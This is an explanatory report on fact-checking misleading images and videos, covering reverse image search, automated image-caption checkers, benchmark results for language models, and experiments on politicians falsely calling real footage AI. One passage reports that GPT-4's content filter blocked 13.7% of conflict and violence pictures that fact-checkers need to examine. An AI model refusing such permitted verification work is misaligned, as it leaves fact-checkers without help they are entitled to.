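Finding out why a picture was made can also expose a fake. In one example from Tonglet and colleagues, a picture that supposedly showed the discovery of giant human skeletons was an artist's entry in a digital art competition. The artist's purpose was harmless, so the picture was described openly on the original page.

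The table shows which answers refute the caption for each of these clips and for the firework video discussed below.

| Shared as France in autumn 2026 | What it shows | What refutes the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Man shooting fireworks | Georgia, late 2024 | Date and place |
| Burnt cars and a smashed bus shelter | Paris, December 2022 | Date |
| Police with shields and batons | A scene from March 2023 or earlier | Date |
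| Firefighters hosing riot police | Lille, January 2026 | Date |
| Looters in a sports shop | Los Angeles, November 2023 | Date and place |
| Vendors selling "looted" goods | Madrid, by 12 October 2026 | Place, and date for the 17 October riots |
| Young men dancing with guns | The filming of a rap video | Motivation |

### How well models answered the questions

Tonglet and colleagues also tested whether software could answer the five questions. Their program ran a Google reverse image search, selected up to three of the pages it found, and gave them to a language model (Llama 2, LLaVA 1.5 or GPT-4), with or without the picture. The program could not use other organisations' fact-checks or anything published after the fact-check of that picture.

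| Question | What the test measured | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Search found a usable page with an earlier copy | 66.2% |
| Source | Overlap in wording with the correct answer | 8% |
| Date | Exact date | 7.6% |
| Date | Correct year | 19.8% |
| Location | Closeness on the map, where 100% is perfect | 49.5% |
| Motivation | Overlap in wording with the correct answer | 20% |

The location score is 1 / (1 + d), averaged over the pictures, where d is the error in thousands of kilometres. A model that missed every place by about 1,000 kilometres would score 49.5%, but so could one that made a mixture of near misses and wild guesses. The source score is somewhat harsh. In one case, GPT-4 correctly named the photographer but scored zero because the fact-check had named only the website.

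Given only the picture, the models almost never got the exact date. Llama 2, which can't process pictures and worked only from the web pages, scored highest on word overlap for location. The models seem to have got most of their correct answers about time and place from other people's descriptions of earlier copies, rather than from the picture itself.

Tonglet and colleagues read GPT-4's answers for 100 pictures and judged 31.9% at least partly correct. In another 20.4%, GPT-4 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. It based 17.9% on irrelevant pages, and its content filter blocked 13.7%, mainly for pictures of conflict and violence, which fact-checkers often have to examine.

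These results are a historical baseline, because Tonglet and colleagues' program searched only once, while current models can run several searches, open the pages and try again when the first attempt fails. A follow-up, *COVE* (2025), first predicts a picture's true context and then uses it to judge the caption. Better models still can't use an earlier copy they can't access, and their program generally couldn't read social media posts that a person can open in a browser.

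### The firework video, from start to finish

In October 2026, a video of a man shooting fireworks in front of a crowd went viral with the false claim that it showed the protests in France. The Quint's *Old Video from Georgia Falsely Linked to Protests in France* (2026) describes how the Indian news site checked it.

The first step was a reverse image search with Google Lens. It led to a post with similar footage, uploaded on 2 December 2024, whose Polish caption translates as "Fireworks at anti-government protest in Georgia". The French student protests began in late September 2026. If the footage is the same, the upload date alone refutes the claim that it shows those protests, even if the person who posted it was wrong about Georgia.

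People let off fireworks at many protests, so the two videos could look similar and still show different events. To be sure, a checker would play them side by side and look for details that wouldn't recur, such as the man's stance as a rocket leaves or the position of someone in the crowd. If these details match in several frames, the clips come from the same recording, or at least show the same few seconds.

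The Quint then looked for the place and found a post about the same incident by the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which described protesters using a makeshift firework gun against riot police in the Georgian capital. The caption placed the scene on the third night of clashes, so the recording may be slightly older than the post of 2 December. An Associated Press report confirmed that protesters in Georgia had used fireworks against riot police after the government suspended talks on joining the European Union, but it doesn't identify the man in the video.

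The Quint did not name the person who filmed the video, so its source remained unconfirmed. That didn't affect the verdict, because a checker can show that the footage isn't from France in 2026 without knowing who filmed it. A checker who wanted to use the footage as evidence of what happened in Georgia would need to know more, including who filmed it and what happened before the clip begins.

### When there is no original to find

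Finding the original can be enough to debunk a cheapfake, because the original shows what the camera recorded, and often when and where. Fully synthetic media has no original recording, so a search can at most find an earlier copy of the fake. That copy can still help if the first person to post it said it was AI-generated.

A search that finds no earlier copy of a clip only slightly raises the chance that the clip is synthetic. Suppose a checker receives 200 clips on the night of a riot, of which 100 are new and genuine, 50 are old with false captions, and 50 are fully synthetic. The search finds earlier copies of about two-thirds of the old clips, or 33, and nothing for the other 167 clips. Fifty of those 167 are synthetic, so a clip with no match has a 30% chance of being synthetic, up from 25% before the search.

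The kind of comparison that places a real clip in Madrid can also show that a synthetic clip doesn't match its supposed location. During the French unrest, a video spread that supposedly showed migrants hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower, and one copy on X had more than six million views. Meta's identification tool found AI signatures in it. Lee and Summers also compared the video with authentic photographs of the tower and found that the pole at the top was wrong and the people on the upper platform were too large.

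They also had to rule out a possible original. Activists had unfurled a smaller Palestinian flag on the tower's first floor in May 2026, but Al Jazeera's footage of this looked nothing like the viral video. A checker in a hurry might have found the May report and concluded that the video was old but genuine.

A lip-synced deepfake is easier to trace, because most of each frame comes from a real video. In the von der Leyen deepfake, the researchers changed only her lips. On an 8 by 8 grid, a speaker's mouth might fill one or two squares, so a perceptual hash of the deepfake would differ from that of the original Vatican News interview by a few bits at most. A search for one of its frames could lead to the interview, where anyone can hear what she said. The search would probably find nothing if the maker started from footage that isn't online, such as a private recording, or if the clip were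 fully synthetic.

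## Automated comparison of an image with its caption

Image–caption checking automates part of the work of tracing a picture. A program takes a picture and a claim about it, and checks whether the claim misuses the picture. Because it has the caption, it can in principle accept the Dubai airport video when the caption says "Dubai" and reject it when the caption says "Riyadh", which an AI-media detector can't do. *UNMATCH* (2026) describes one such program and treats the authenticity of the pixels as a separate problem. The earliest programs compared only the picture and its captions, while many current ones also search the web.

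### How COSMOS works

Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021), in *COSMOS*, presented what they call the first automated method for detecting out-of-context images. It takes a picture and two captions that have appeared with it, and decides whether the captions conflict. It works in five steps:

1. Software replaces names in the captions with general words, so "Granby" becomes "location".
2. An object detector draws boxes around up to 10 objects in the picture.
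3. A neural network scores how well each caption matches each box, and the program keeps the best box for each caption.
4. The program checks whether the two boxes cover the same object. It divides the area they share by the total area they cover, and counts a result above 0.5 as a match.
5. A language model scores how similar the captions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If the boxes match and this score is below 0.5, the program flags the picture.

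Aneja and colleagues illustrate the idea in their 2021 competition with a photograph of Barack Obama and the scientist Anthony Fauci in a laboratory. One caption says they are in Wuhan in 2015 for a "bat" project, and the other says they are in Maryland in 2014 learning about an Ebola vaccine. The captions give conflicting accounts of the same people, so the program should flag them. Another photograph has one caption about a woman at a zoo party and another about a baby giraffe's first birthday. The program should not flag these captions, because they describe different parts of the same scene.

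Aneja and colleagues trained the network without labelling any false captions. They collected about 200,000 pictures with 450,000 captions, mostly from news websites. They gave the network each picture with its own caption and a random caption from another picture, and adjusted the network until the picture's own caption tended to score higher. For the test, they labelled 1,700 pictures by hand, half of them with conflicting captions. COSMOS classified 85% correctly, compared with 77% for a language model that used only the captions.

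### The "Detecting Cheapfakes" challenges

The 2021 competition used COSMOS as its baseline. On a public test of 1,000 pictures, it was 82% accurate and took 35 milliseconds per picture. It found 77% of the conflicts, and 85% of its warnings were correct.

If half the pictures had conflicting captions, as in the original test, those figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 14% of the rest. Conflicts are probably much rarer on a news website. If 50 pictures in 1,000 had conflicting captions, the program would flag about 39 of them and about 129 others, so only 23% of its warnings would be correct.

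*ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (Aneja, Midoglu and colleagues, 2022) added a second task, in which the program sees only one caption and decides whether it is genuine. The paper cites an experiment in which people without a search engine were right only about 65% of the time on a similar task. *Grand Challenge On Detecting Cheapfakes* (Dang-Nguyen, Khan and colleagues, 2023) kept both tasks and tested entries on another 1,000 pictures hidden from entrants.

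Some researchers tried to improve the comparison of captions, though this solves only part of the problem. For example, *Cheap-fake Detection with LLM using Prompt Engineering* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to describe how the two captions relate in meaning.

### Captions that fit the picture

A conflict between two captions doesn't show which one is false, and both may be. The organisers of the challenges acknowledge this and say the first task is meant to help fact-checkers narrow their search.

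The program also needs a second caption. COSMOS found extra captions through reverse image search, as a fact-checker would. Someone who has found the original caption that way has already done much of the checking. If both captions repeat the same false claim, the program finds no conflict.

Recaptioning can also change very little of the text. "Smoke rises over the airport in Dubai" and "Smoke rises over the airport in Riyadh" differ by one word, so a language model would probably rate them as very similar. If software first replaced both city names with "location", the sentences would be identical. COSMOS is therefore better suited to captions with very different content than to captions that differ only in a place or date.

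Training on random captions adds to the difficulty because, as Singh and Aneja (2024) point out in *NewsCaption*, these captions often don't match what the picture shows and so are not truly representative of out-of-context use. A program may learn that a flood photograph doesn't belong with a caption about football, but someone who wants to deceive people about a flood will choose a flood photograph. *MultiCaption* (2026) concludes that in many real posts, nobody can reliably judge the claim without the picture's original context.

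### Searching for evidence

Newer programs try to recover that context from the web. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. The model rewrites a post as a clear claim, lists who, what, where, when and why, and writes search queries. The program runs these queries through Google, does a reverse image search, and removes social media posts and websites known to be unreliable from the results. A second model extracts relevant passages from the remaining pages. A small classifier called TRENT then compares the picture, the post and the passages, and gives a verdict.

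One post claimed that a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman training at an Al Qaeda camp. The search found that the photograph was from 1978 and that the woman the post seemed to refer to was born in 1982. These dates refute the claim, even though the picture may match it.

A search can also find pages that are relevant but don't settle the question. *SAFE-MR* (2026) gives the example of a real aerial photograph of a flood. A news report about flooding in the town named in the caption doesn't establish where or when the photograph was taken. A program that treats the report as confirmation of the caption has checked only that the town flooded.

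### Artificial mismatches and real posts

Programs are much better at detecting false captions that researchers created automatically than those that people wrote to mislead. One program, TRENT, scored 92.5 out of 100 on NewsCLIPpings+, a dataset in which software paired news photographs with captions from other news photographs. It scored 63.1 on X-POSE, a collection of 5,704 real posts from X.

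The X-POSE score is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 for misleading posts and the F1 for truthful ones. The F1 for each group combines the share of the program's labels for that group that are correct with the share of the group's posts that it finds. Random guessing would score about 50 here, because the two groups are nearly equal in size.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a shortcut. When the search finds the article a news photograph came from, it often finds the original caption too. Because a true caption resembles that text much more closely than a swapped one does, a program can get the right answer without checking any facts. MUSE, a simple program that measures only such similarities, scored 90.0 on NewsCLIPpings+ but 53.4 on X-POSE.

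The real posts also have less reliable labels. These come from Community Notes, a system in which X's users write corrections and rate each other's. One post joked that a politician speaking behind a bulletproof screen looked frozen in an ice cube. Its label was "misinformation", although 185 of the 192 people who rated the note found it unhelpful. TRENT's score rose to 70.8 on 120 posts whose notes at least 90% of raters found helpful. Poor labels therefore seem to explain some of the gap, but far from all of it.

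The retrieved passages added only about four points to TRENT's score on the full test, which was 59.2 without them. The gain may be small partly because some passages repeat the false claim. A post accused students at Columbia University of misspelling "Palestine", but the photograph showed the University of Ottawa. The search found a partisan website that made the same accusation, and TRENT accepted the post.

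General-purpose models did no better with the same passages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.3, Grok 4 Fast 57.7, GPT-5.4 Mini 57.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57.2.

### Results on fact-checked claims

The most encouraging results come from *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 25,000 claims taken from the work of 104 fact-checking organisations. *VeriTaS* adds 1,000 claims for each quarter, so it can test models on claims newer than their training data. On claims from early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash with web search was 90.5% accurate and Claude Opus 4.6 was 89.6% accurate. The models could use only pages published before each claim.

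Rothermel and colleagues prefer a measure that penalises confident mistakes. They score each claim from −1 (misleading) to +1 (acceptable) and average the squares of the errors. Rating a false claim as certainly true gives an error of 2, which counts as 4, while answering "not sure" counts as 1. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 did better, averaging 0.183 to Gemini 3 Flash's 0.275. A model would score about 0.183 if it got one claim in 22 completely wrong and the rest exactly right. The researchers consider 0.1 a reasonable standard, and no model reached it.

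Several differences may explain why these results are so much better than those on X-POSE. Language models had rewritten every VeriTaS claim as a clear, self-contained statement, while a real post may be a joke or a hint. The tested models could run up to five searches of their own, whereas on X-POSE they received passages that another model had selected. Some VeriTaS claims also have no picture or video. Because fact-checkers rarely publish articles about true claims, Rothermel and colleagues had language models write corrected versions of false ones until half the claims in the collection were true.

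*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which programs checked real image–text claims. A verdict counted as correct only if the program had also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had used. The winning team, HUMANE, met this standard on 54.5% of 352 claims, compared with 11.4% for the organisers' baseline. These figures may somewhat understate the programs' performance, since a program could find good evidence that the annotators had not used. The automated scoring of evidence also agreed only weakly with human ratings.

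The programs were particularly bad at recognising when the evidence was insufficient. "Not enough evidence" was the correct verdict for only about 21 claims, a small sample. HUMANE got none of them right, and the weak baseline did best, with 19%. This weakness matters for unresolved items like the recording of Keir Starmer supposedly insulting Liverpool.

The table compares these tests. The scores measure different things, so they don't form a single ranking.

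| Test | Material | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | News photographs, each with two captions | COSMOS | 85% accuracy |
| NewsCLIPpings+ | News photographs with captions swapped by software | TRENT | 92.5 out of 100 |
| X-POSE | Real posts from X | TRENT | 63.1 macro-F1 |
| AVerImaTeC | Fact-checked claims with images | HUMANE | 54.5% correct with enough evidence |
| VeriTaS, early 2026 | Rewritten claims, most with media | Gemini 3 Flash with search | 90.5% accuracy |

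### Correct verdicts without good reasons

A picture found online may have no caption to check. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge a picture without one. Its dataset, EviLens, has 10,174 images, including real photographs and AI-generated pictures. The models must decide whether the situation shown is factual, regardless of how the image was made. In one example, a program has to find out whether a museum had opened or was still under construction.

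When GPT-5.5 judged images from the picture alone, without searching, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on factual and non-factual pictures) was 75.9%. But it gave a correct verdict with sufficient evidence for only 3.7% of the 1,527 test images, so about 95% of its correct verdicts lacked adequate support. This is unsurprising for a model that can't look anything up, but users may not realise how little evidence supports a confident answer.

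Wang and colleagues also built a program that searches the web, reads pages and re-examines details in the picture. Their best version used a small model trained for the task. Its balanced accuracy was 79.1%, only slightly higher than GPT-5.5's without search, but the program gave a correct verdict with sufficient evidence for 52.3% of the images. The search therefore improved the reasons much more than the verdicts. That would help a fact-checker who has to publish an explanation, although about a third of the program's correct verdicts still lacked enough evidence.

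### Asking a chatbot

When people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, its answer depends heavily on whether it searches the web. The table shows how accurate some general models were on the VeriTaS claims from early 2026.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
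| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |

Newer models may do better, but a model has no information about events after its training unless it looks them up. Without search, the models made markedly more errors on claims from after their training data ended.

Some models also tend towards one answer. In Wang and colleagues' test without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 97% of the non-factual pictures but only 29% of the factual ones, while GLM-4.6V, from the Chinese company Z.ai, correctly identified 24% of the non-factual pictures and 95% of the factual ones. Two people who upload the same picture to different chatbots could therefore get opposite answers that mostly reflect each model's general tendency.

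Searching can also mislead a chatbot, especially when a fake shows a real event. For example, Grok and Google Lens made mistakes about fake imagery of the Huntingdon train attack. Genuine reports of the attack may have contributed, although the cause isn't clear.

A program that scores well on a collection of images may still be of little help to its users, because they also have to understand its explanation and know when to doubt it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, gave people Sniffer, a program that checks whether a picture and its text agree and then looks for evidence. The study notes that earlier research had not established whether such programs help people who come across out-of-context images.

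### What a search for evidence adds for deepfakes

A search for evidence can show that the event in a deepfake lacks support. A program given the fake video of Starmer announcing a curfew should find no official record of a curfew and reject the claim. It should also reject an old, genuine clip of Starmer with a caption about the curfew. Both verdicts are useful, but they don't show which video is synthetic.

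A synthetic picture can also pass the check. EviLens includes AI-generated pictures that count as "supported" because the situations they show are factual. That label is correct for the question the program is given, but a reader could take it to mean that a camera recorded the scene. The AI-generated video of the Gosport protest could also pass if a program checked only whether the march took place.

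Rothermel and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by rating authenticity and context separately. VeriTaS includes genuine, conventionally edited and AI-generated media. A fabricated picture doesn't by itself make a claim misleading, so a caption that accurately describes a picture as AI-generated can pass. People who checked the automated ratings agreed with 91% of those for context but only 73% of those for authenticity. Staged scenes and screenshots of fabricated pictures were among the difficult cases.

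An AI-generated picture may also fit its claim except for one detail. *MIC* (2026) describes a model built to find such details and a dataset of 8,812 image–claim pairs for training and testing it. It cites a fact-checker who used knowledge of Nigerian driving rules to expose an AI-generated picture. Such a detail can refute a caption without showing that the picture is AI-generated. For example, a car driving on the left would count against a caption that placed it in Nigeria, where traffic keeps to the right, but a genuine photograph from Britain could show the same thing.

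## Choosing and combining the checks

The table shows the most that each method can do by itself against the claim that an item shows a particular event or remark. "Refutes" means a clear result can prove the claim false, "doubt" means it can only give a reason for suspicion, and "nothing" means it has no bearing on the claim. Deepfakes have two rows because only partly synthetic ones, such as face swaps, have an original to find.

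| Media | Earlier copies | Provenance record | Watermark | Media forensics | AI-media detector | Image–caption checking | Evidence about the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recaptioned | Refutes | Refutes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Refutes | Refutes |
| Edited | Refutes | Doubt | Nothing | Doubt | Nothing | Refutes | Refutes |
| Partly synthetic | Refutes | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Refutes | Refutes |
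| Fully synthetic | Refutes in some cases | Refutes | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Refutes | Refutes |

Image–caption checking programs make too many mistakes for their verdicts to count as proof, so only the pages they find can refute a claim. A watermark only raises doubt, because the AI tool may just have blurred a background, as with Khanna's photograph. An earlier copy of a fully synthetic clip refutes the claim if the copy predates the event or the clip's maker admitted using AI. In the table, "evidence about the event" includes official records, full transcripts and real photographs of the place.

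An edited clip may need separate searches for its pictures and its sound. Full Fact's *Video of Flydubai plane isn’t from Israel flight attack incident* (2026) examined a video that supposedly came from a flight on which a pilot was reportedly stabbed. The video combined pictures of a different flight over Dubai with sound from a 2022 video of turbulence. A reverse image search could find the source of the pictures but not of the screams or voices.

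Finding an original can also mislead a checker when it shows the same event as the fake. After an Israeli strike on Sanaa airport in Yemen, someone used AI to turn a genuine photograph of the scene into a video. EBU's *AI-generated video of attack on Sanaa airport based on genuine photo* notes that posts often showed the video next to the photograph, with a credit to Reuters, which made the video look authentic. The photograph is evidence of the damage, but the AI invented all the movement in the video.

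### An order of work

The times below are rough estimates for a viral post.

| Step | Time | What a clear result rules out | What an empty result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact claim | A minute or two | Nothing yet | – |
| 2. Search for earlier copies | Minutes | That the item shows a later event | New footage, new fakes and old footage the search missed |
| 3. Read any provenance record or watermark | Minutes | A false date, or an untouched camera original | Almost everything, since most files have neither |
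| 4. Examine the file | Minutes for a detector, hours for a forensic examiner | At best, that the recording is unaltered | False captions and well-made fakes |
| 5. Seek independent confirmation | Minutes to days | That the event happened as described, or that the item shows the right place | Private events that left no record |

The first step is to state the claim, because the claim determines what evidence would disprove it. A useful statement names the person or event, the date and the place. If a post contains several clips, each needs its own statement.

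Reading a watermark is about as quick as searching for earlier copies, but a search can expose more kinds of misleading media. ImageWhisperer's tally from May 2026 included 130 recaptioned items, 12 edited ones and 60 deepfakes. A search could settle 86 of these 202 cases if it found earlier copies of two-thirds of the recaptioned items, which is about the rate in the test by Tonglet and colleagues. A watermark reader could help with only 60, even if every deepfake carried a watermark.

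Searching first also makes a detector's warnings more reliable, because it leaves fewer cheapfakes for the detector to flag wrongly. At the rates Miyachi and Uys measured on circulating video, a detector would flag about 35 of the 60 deepfakes and 20 of the 142 cheapfakes, so 64% of its warnings would be correct. If the search had already removed those 86 recaptioned items, the detector would wrongly flag about eight of the remaining 56 cheapfakes, and 82% of its warnings would be correct.

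Confirming the event comes last because it can take days, and because a checker who already knows that an attack happened may examine the footage less carefully. This step should come earlier when the event would have left an obvious public record. For a supposed national curfew, looking for the official announcement is quicker than analysing the video.

A checker can stop as soon as a result refutes the exact claim. But passing all five steps doesn't prove that an item is genuine. Proving that takes positive evidence, such as a second recording of the same moment from another angle.

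### Riyadh airport, October 2026

In October 2026, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh. Israel National News' *Footage shows deadly Houthi missile strike on Riyadh airport* (2026) reports at least 13 deaths and more than 300 injuries. Full Fact's *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* (2026) examined clips shared as footage of the attacks on 10 and 11 October. One was AI-generated and another was old footage of Dubai airport. A compilation also included a genuine video of the attacks.

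A single verdict on that compilation would be wrong about part of it. The exact claim for each clip is that it shows Riyadh airport on one of those two days. Even a perfect AI-media detector would group the Dubai footage with the genuine video.

A search can tell them apart, because a copy of the Dubai footage from before 10 October refutes the caption. Full Fact used an earlier copy to check a video of a blaze that circulated as the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh on 3 March. There had been a limited fire at the embassy, but *Video of blaze doesn’t show aftermath of drone attack on US embassy* reports that the footage had been online since at least 6 February.

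Generated footage of the airport attacks was harder to expose with automated tools. A video posted on 8 October supposedly showed a missile destroying a Saudia airliner near a terminal. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) reports that fact-checkers ran it through five tools, including readers for Google's and OpenAI's watermarks, and none gave a strong signal that AI had made it.

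They then watched the video in slow motion. The explosion turned a small service vehicle into something like a flat cardboard cutout, and the debris shrank as it tumbled. The vehicle also had a yellow front that actually belonged to a lift behind it. In photographs of the real wreckage, the terminal's roofline and its distance from the plane were different. A Saudia airliner had been destroyed that day, but none of the real images then circulating showed the missile hitting it.

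Fact-checkers have found similar problems with other fakes of attacks in the region. Thai PBS's *Viral video claiming Iranian attack on Dubai Airport confirmed as AI-generated* compared one video with Google Maps, and *Video Does NOT Show Burning Plane, Airport Terminal In Dubai* (Payne, 2026) checked another. In November, Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) covered a video of a supposedly damaged skyscraper in Riyadh.

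| Fake | What the tools reported | Evidence from outside the file |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner hit at Riyadh airport | No strong signal from five tools | The terminal and the plane's position don't match real photographs |
| Attack on Dubai airport | 58% likely to be AI | The real boarding area has no "DUBAI" lettering |
| Burning plane and terminal in Dubai | 99.8% likely to be AI | An airport official described only "minor damage" |
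| Damaged PIF Tower in Riyadh | Two tools reported editing or AI | Established outlets covering the attack didn't carry the clip |

All four videos are fake, but the tools' scores for them range from almost nothing to near certainty, so the comparisons with the real buildings are better evidence. The lack of news coverage of the PIF Tower clip is weaker evidence, because a bystander's genuine video might take hours to reach a newsroom.

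### JD Vance and "another chance"

On 20 September 2026, a video spread that appeared to show US Vice President JD Vance telling voters that "things are bad", complaining about a "stupid war in Iran" and asking for "a second chance". Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) found that AI had generated it. But Vance really had asked voters to "give us another chance" in a summit recording published five days earlier.

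The answer therefore depends on which claim the checker is testing.

| Claim | Verdict | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| This is a recording of Vance | False | The earlier copy with an AI label; differences from the real room |
| Vance asked voters for another chance | True | The summit recording |
| At the summit, Vance told voters that things were bad | False | The full passage, in which he praised the government's record |

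Vance did ask for another chance at the summit, but he wanted more time to continue "the amazing things" the government was doing; he wasn't apologizing for its failures. Someone who read only that the video was fake could wrongly conclude that he never made the request, and someone who found the real quotation could wrongly accept the rest of the clip.

Searching for earlier copies was particularly useful here. The TikTok account goodguy.ai had posted the video that afternoon with the label "AI-generated", almost five hours before a post on X whose caption mentioned only the video's two million likes. Lead Stories also tried detectors, and some of the results indicated AI. The video probably began as a joke, since the wall behind Vance had a picture of a couch in a heart, apparently a reference to an old false story about him. Viewers who didn't know the story might see only an odd decoration.

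### When someone calls genuine footage AI

In September 2025, a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone dropping a bag from an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated that the video was real and said it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump then said that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI.

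Here the claim to test is that a genuine recording is fake, which changes what the checks can do. A detector's "not AI" result is weak evidence that the video is genuine. At the rates Miyachi and Uys measured, 86% of genuine clips and 42% of fake ones get that result, so if a clip had an even chance of being genuine, the result would raise that chance to only about 67%. The staff's account is much stronger evidence, because they were in a position to know what had happened and had no obvious reason to invent it.

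Someone who wants to discredit a real video can run it through several detectors and publish only a result that labels it AI-generated. If five tools each wrongly flagged 14% of genuine clips, and their mistakes were unrelated, there would be a 53% chance that at least one would flag a given genuine clip. Real tools share some weaknesses, so the true figure is probably lower.

Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake. It isn't clear that Trump gained anything from his answer, or that he was lying rather than guessing. The benefit can be more concrete in a courtroom. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying someone cloned the voice. This argument can have procedural value even if it never persuades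 the judges.

Cheapfakes, like deepfakes, can make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes how Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". Some photographs had been recaptioned, which gave him a reason to cast doubt on others. To answer him, a checker would need to establish when and where each disputed picture was taken.

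### Experiments on the liar's dividend

In five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022, Schiff and colleagues tested whether such denials work. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then read no reply from the politician, while others read an invented reply that called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

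Two of these experiments, the second an exact replication of the first, also varied the evidence. Some people watched a video of the remark, and others read a report based on its transcript. The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations (the same scale as Cohen's d).

| Reply and evidence | February 2021 (2,503 people) | November 2022 (4,432 people) |
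|---|---|---|
| "Hard to know what's true", text | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| "My opponents are behind this", text | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| "Hard to know what's true", video | Not significant | Not significant |
| "My opponents are behind this", video | Not significant | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read only about the scandal said they wouldn't support the politician. Among those who also read a denial, between 32% and 34% said so. Denials won over some people from the opposing party as well as the politician's own.

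Only one of the four tests against video found a benefit. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss, but the wording of the replies may also have mattered. The reply to a video called it a deepfake, which implies that someone deliberately made one, while the reply to a text only denied the report. The one positive result came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes also fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments.

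The evidence is weaker that denials worked by changing what people believed about the facts. Only the last experiment, which used text alone, included a clear question about whether the politician "really said" the words. In that experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply believed the politician had said them, compared with about 35% of those who saw a denial. In another experiment, claiming misinformation gained more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of this "dividend" may therefore come from plain denial, which politicians have long used. In one experiment, adding a fact-check that rejected the denial removed its small benefit.

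A later experiment found a much larger difference with video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants were told the politician was allegedly drunk, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician averaged 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other averaged 4.07 and 3.01.

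This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so the gap may reflect the harm done by apologising as much as the benefit of lying. People who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think the video was manipulated, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. The sample was also small and mostly students. German participants probably knew less about the politicians than American voters would, which may have made the lie easier to accept.

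People may give little thought to how a recording was made. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording that supposedly captured the Sudanese general al-Burhan plotting against civilians. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned that it might be AI. Most of the doubt was based on commenters' politics and their views of the source. If people judge genuine recordings the same way, a false claim that a recording is a deepfake will work best on those who already want to believe the claim. The comments all came from a single post, so they don't show how Sudanese people in general would respond.

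### Labels on AI content and trust in unlabelled posts

When a platform labels AI content, people may assume that everything unlabelled is trustworthy. Suppose 1,000 posts include 60 misleading deepfakes, 140 misleading cheapfakes and 800 posts that aren't misleading. Even if the platform labels all 60 deepfakes, the cheapfakes make up about 15% of the 940 unlabelled posts.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found a related effect with text in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People who saw the warnings rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, they also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared, presumably because people could no longer assume that an unmarked headline had passed a check.

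An experiment with AI labels is more relevant to cheapfakes. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025). Labeling AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, as intended, but also true ones. It also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures.

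One survey gives direct evidence that AI labels can make a false claim more believable when it comes with an unlabelled real picture, but it can't show how large the effect is on a busy platform. Platforms apply labels less consistently than experiments do, and people who often see unlabelled AI videos may learn not to rely on the labels. Platforms could try the remedy that worked for headlines and show positive information about genuine pictures, such as a signed capture date.
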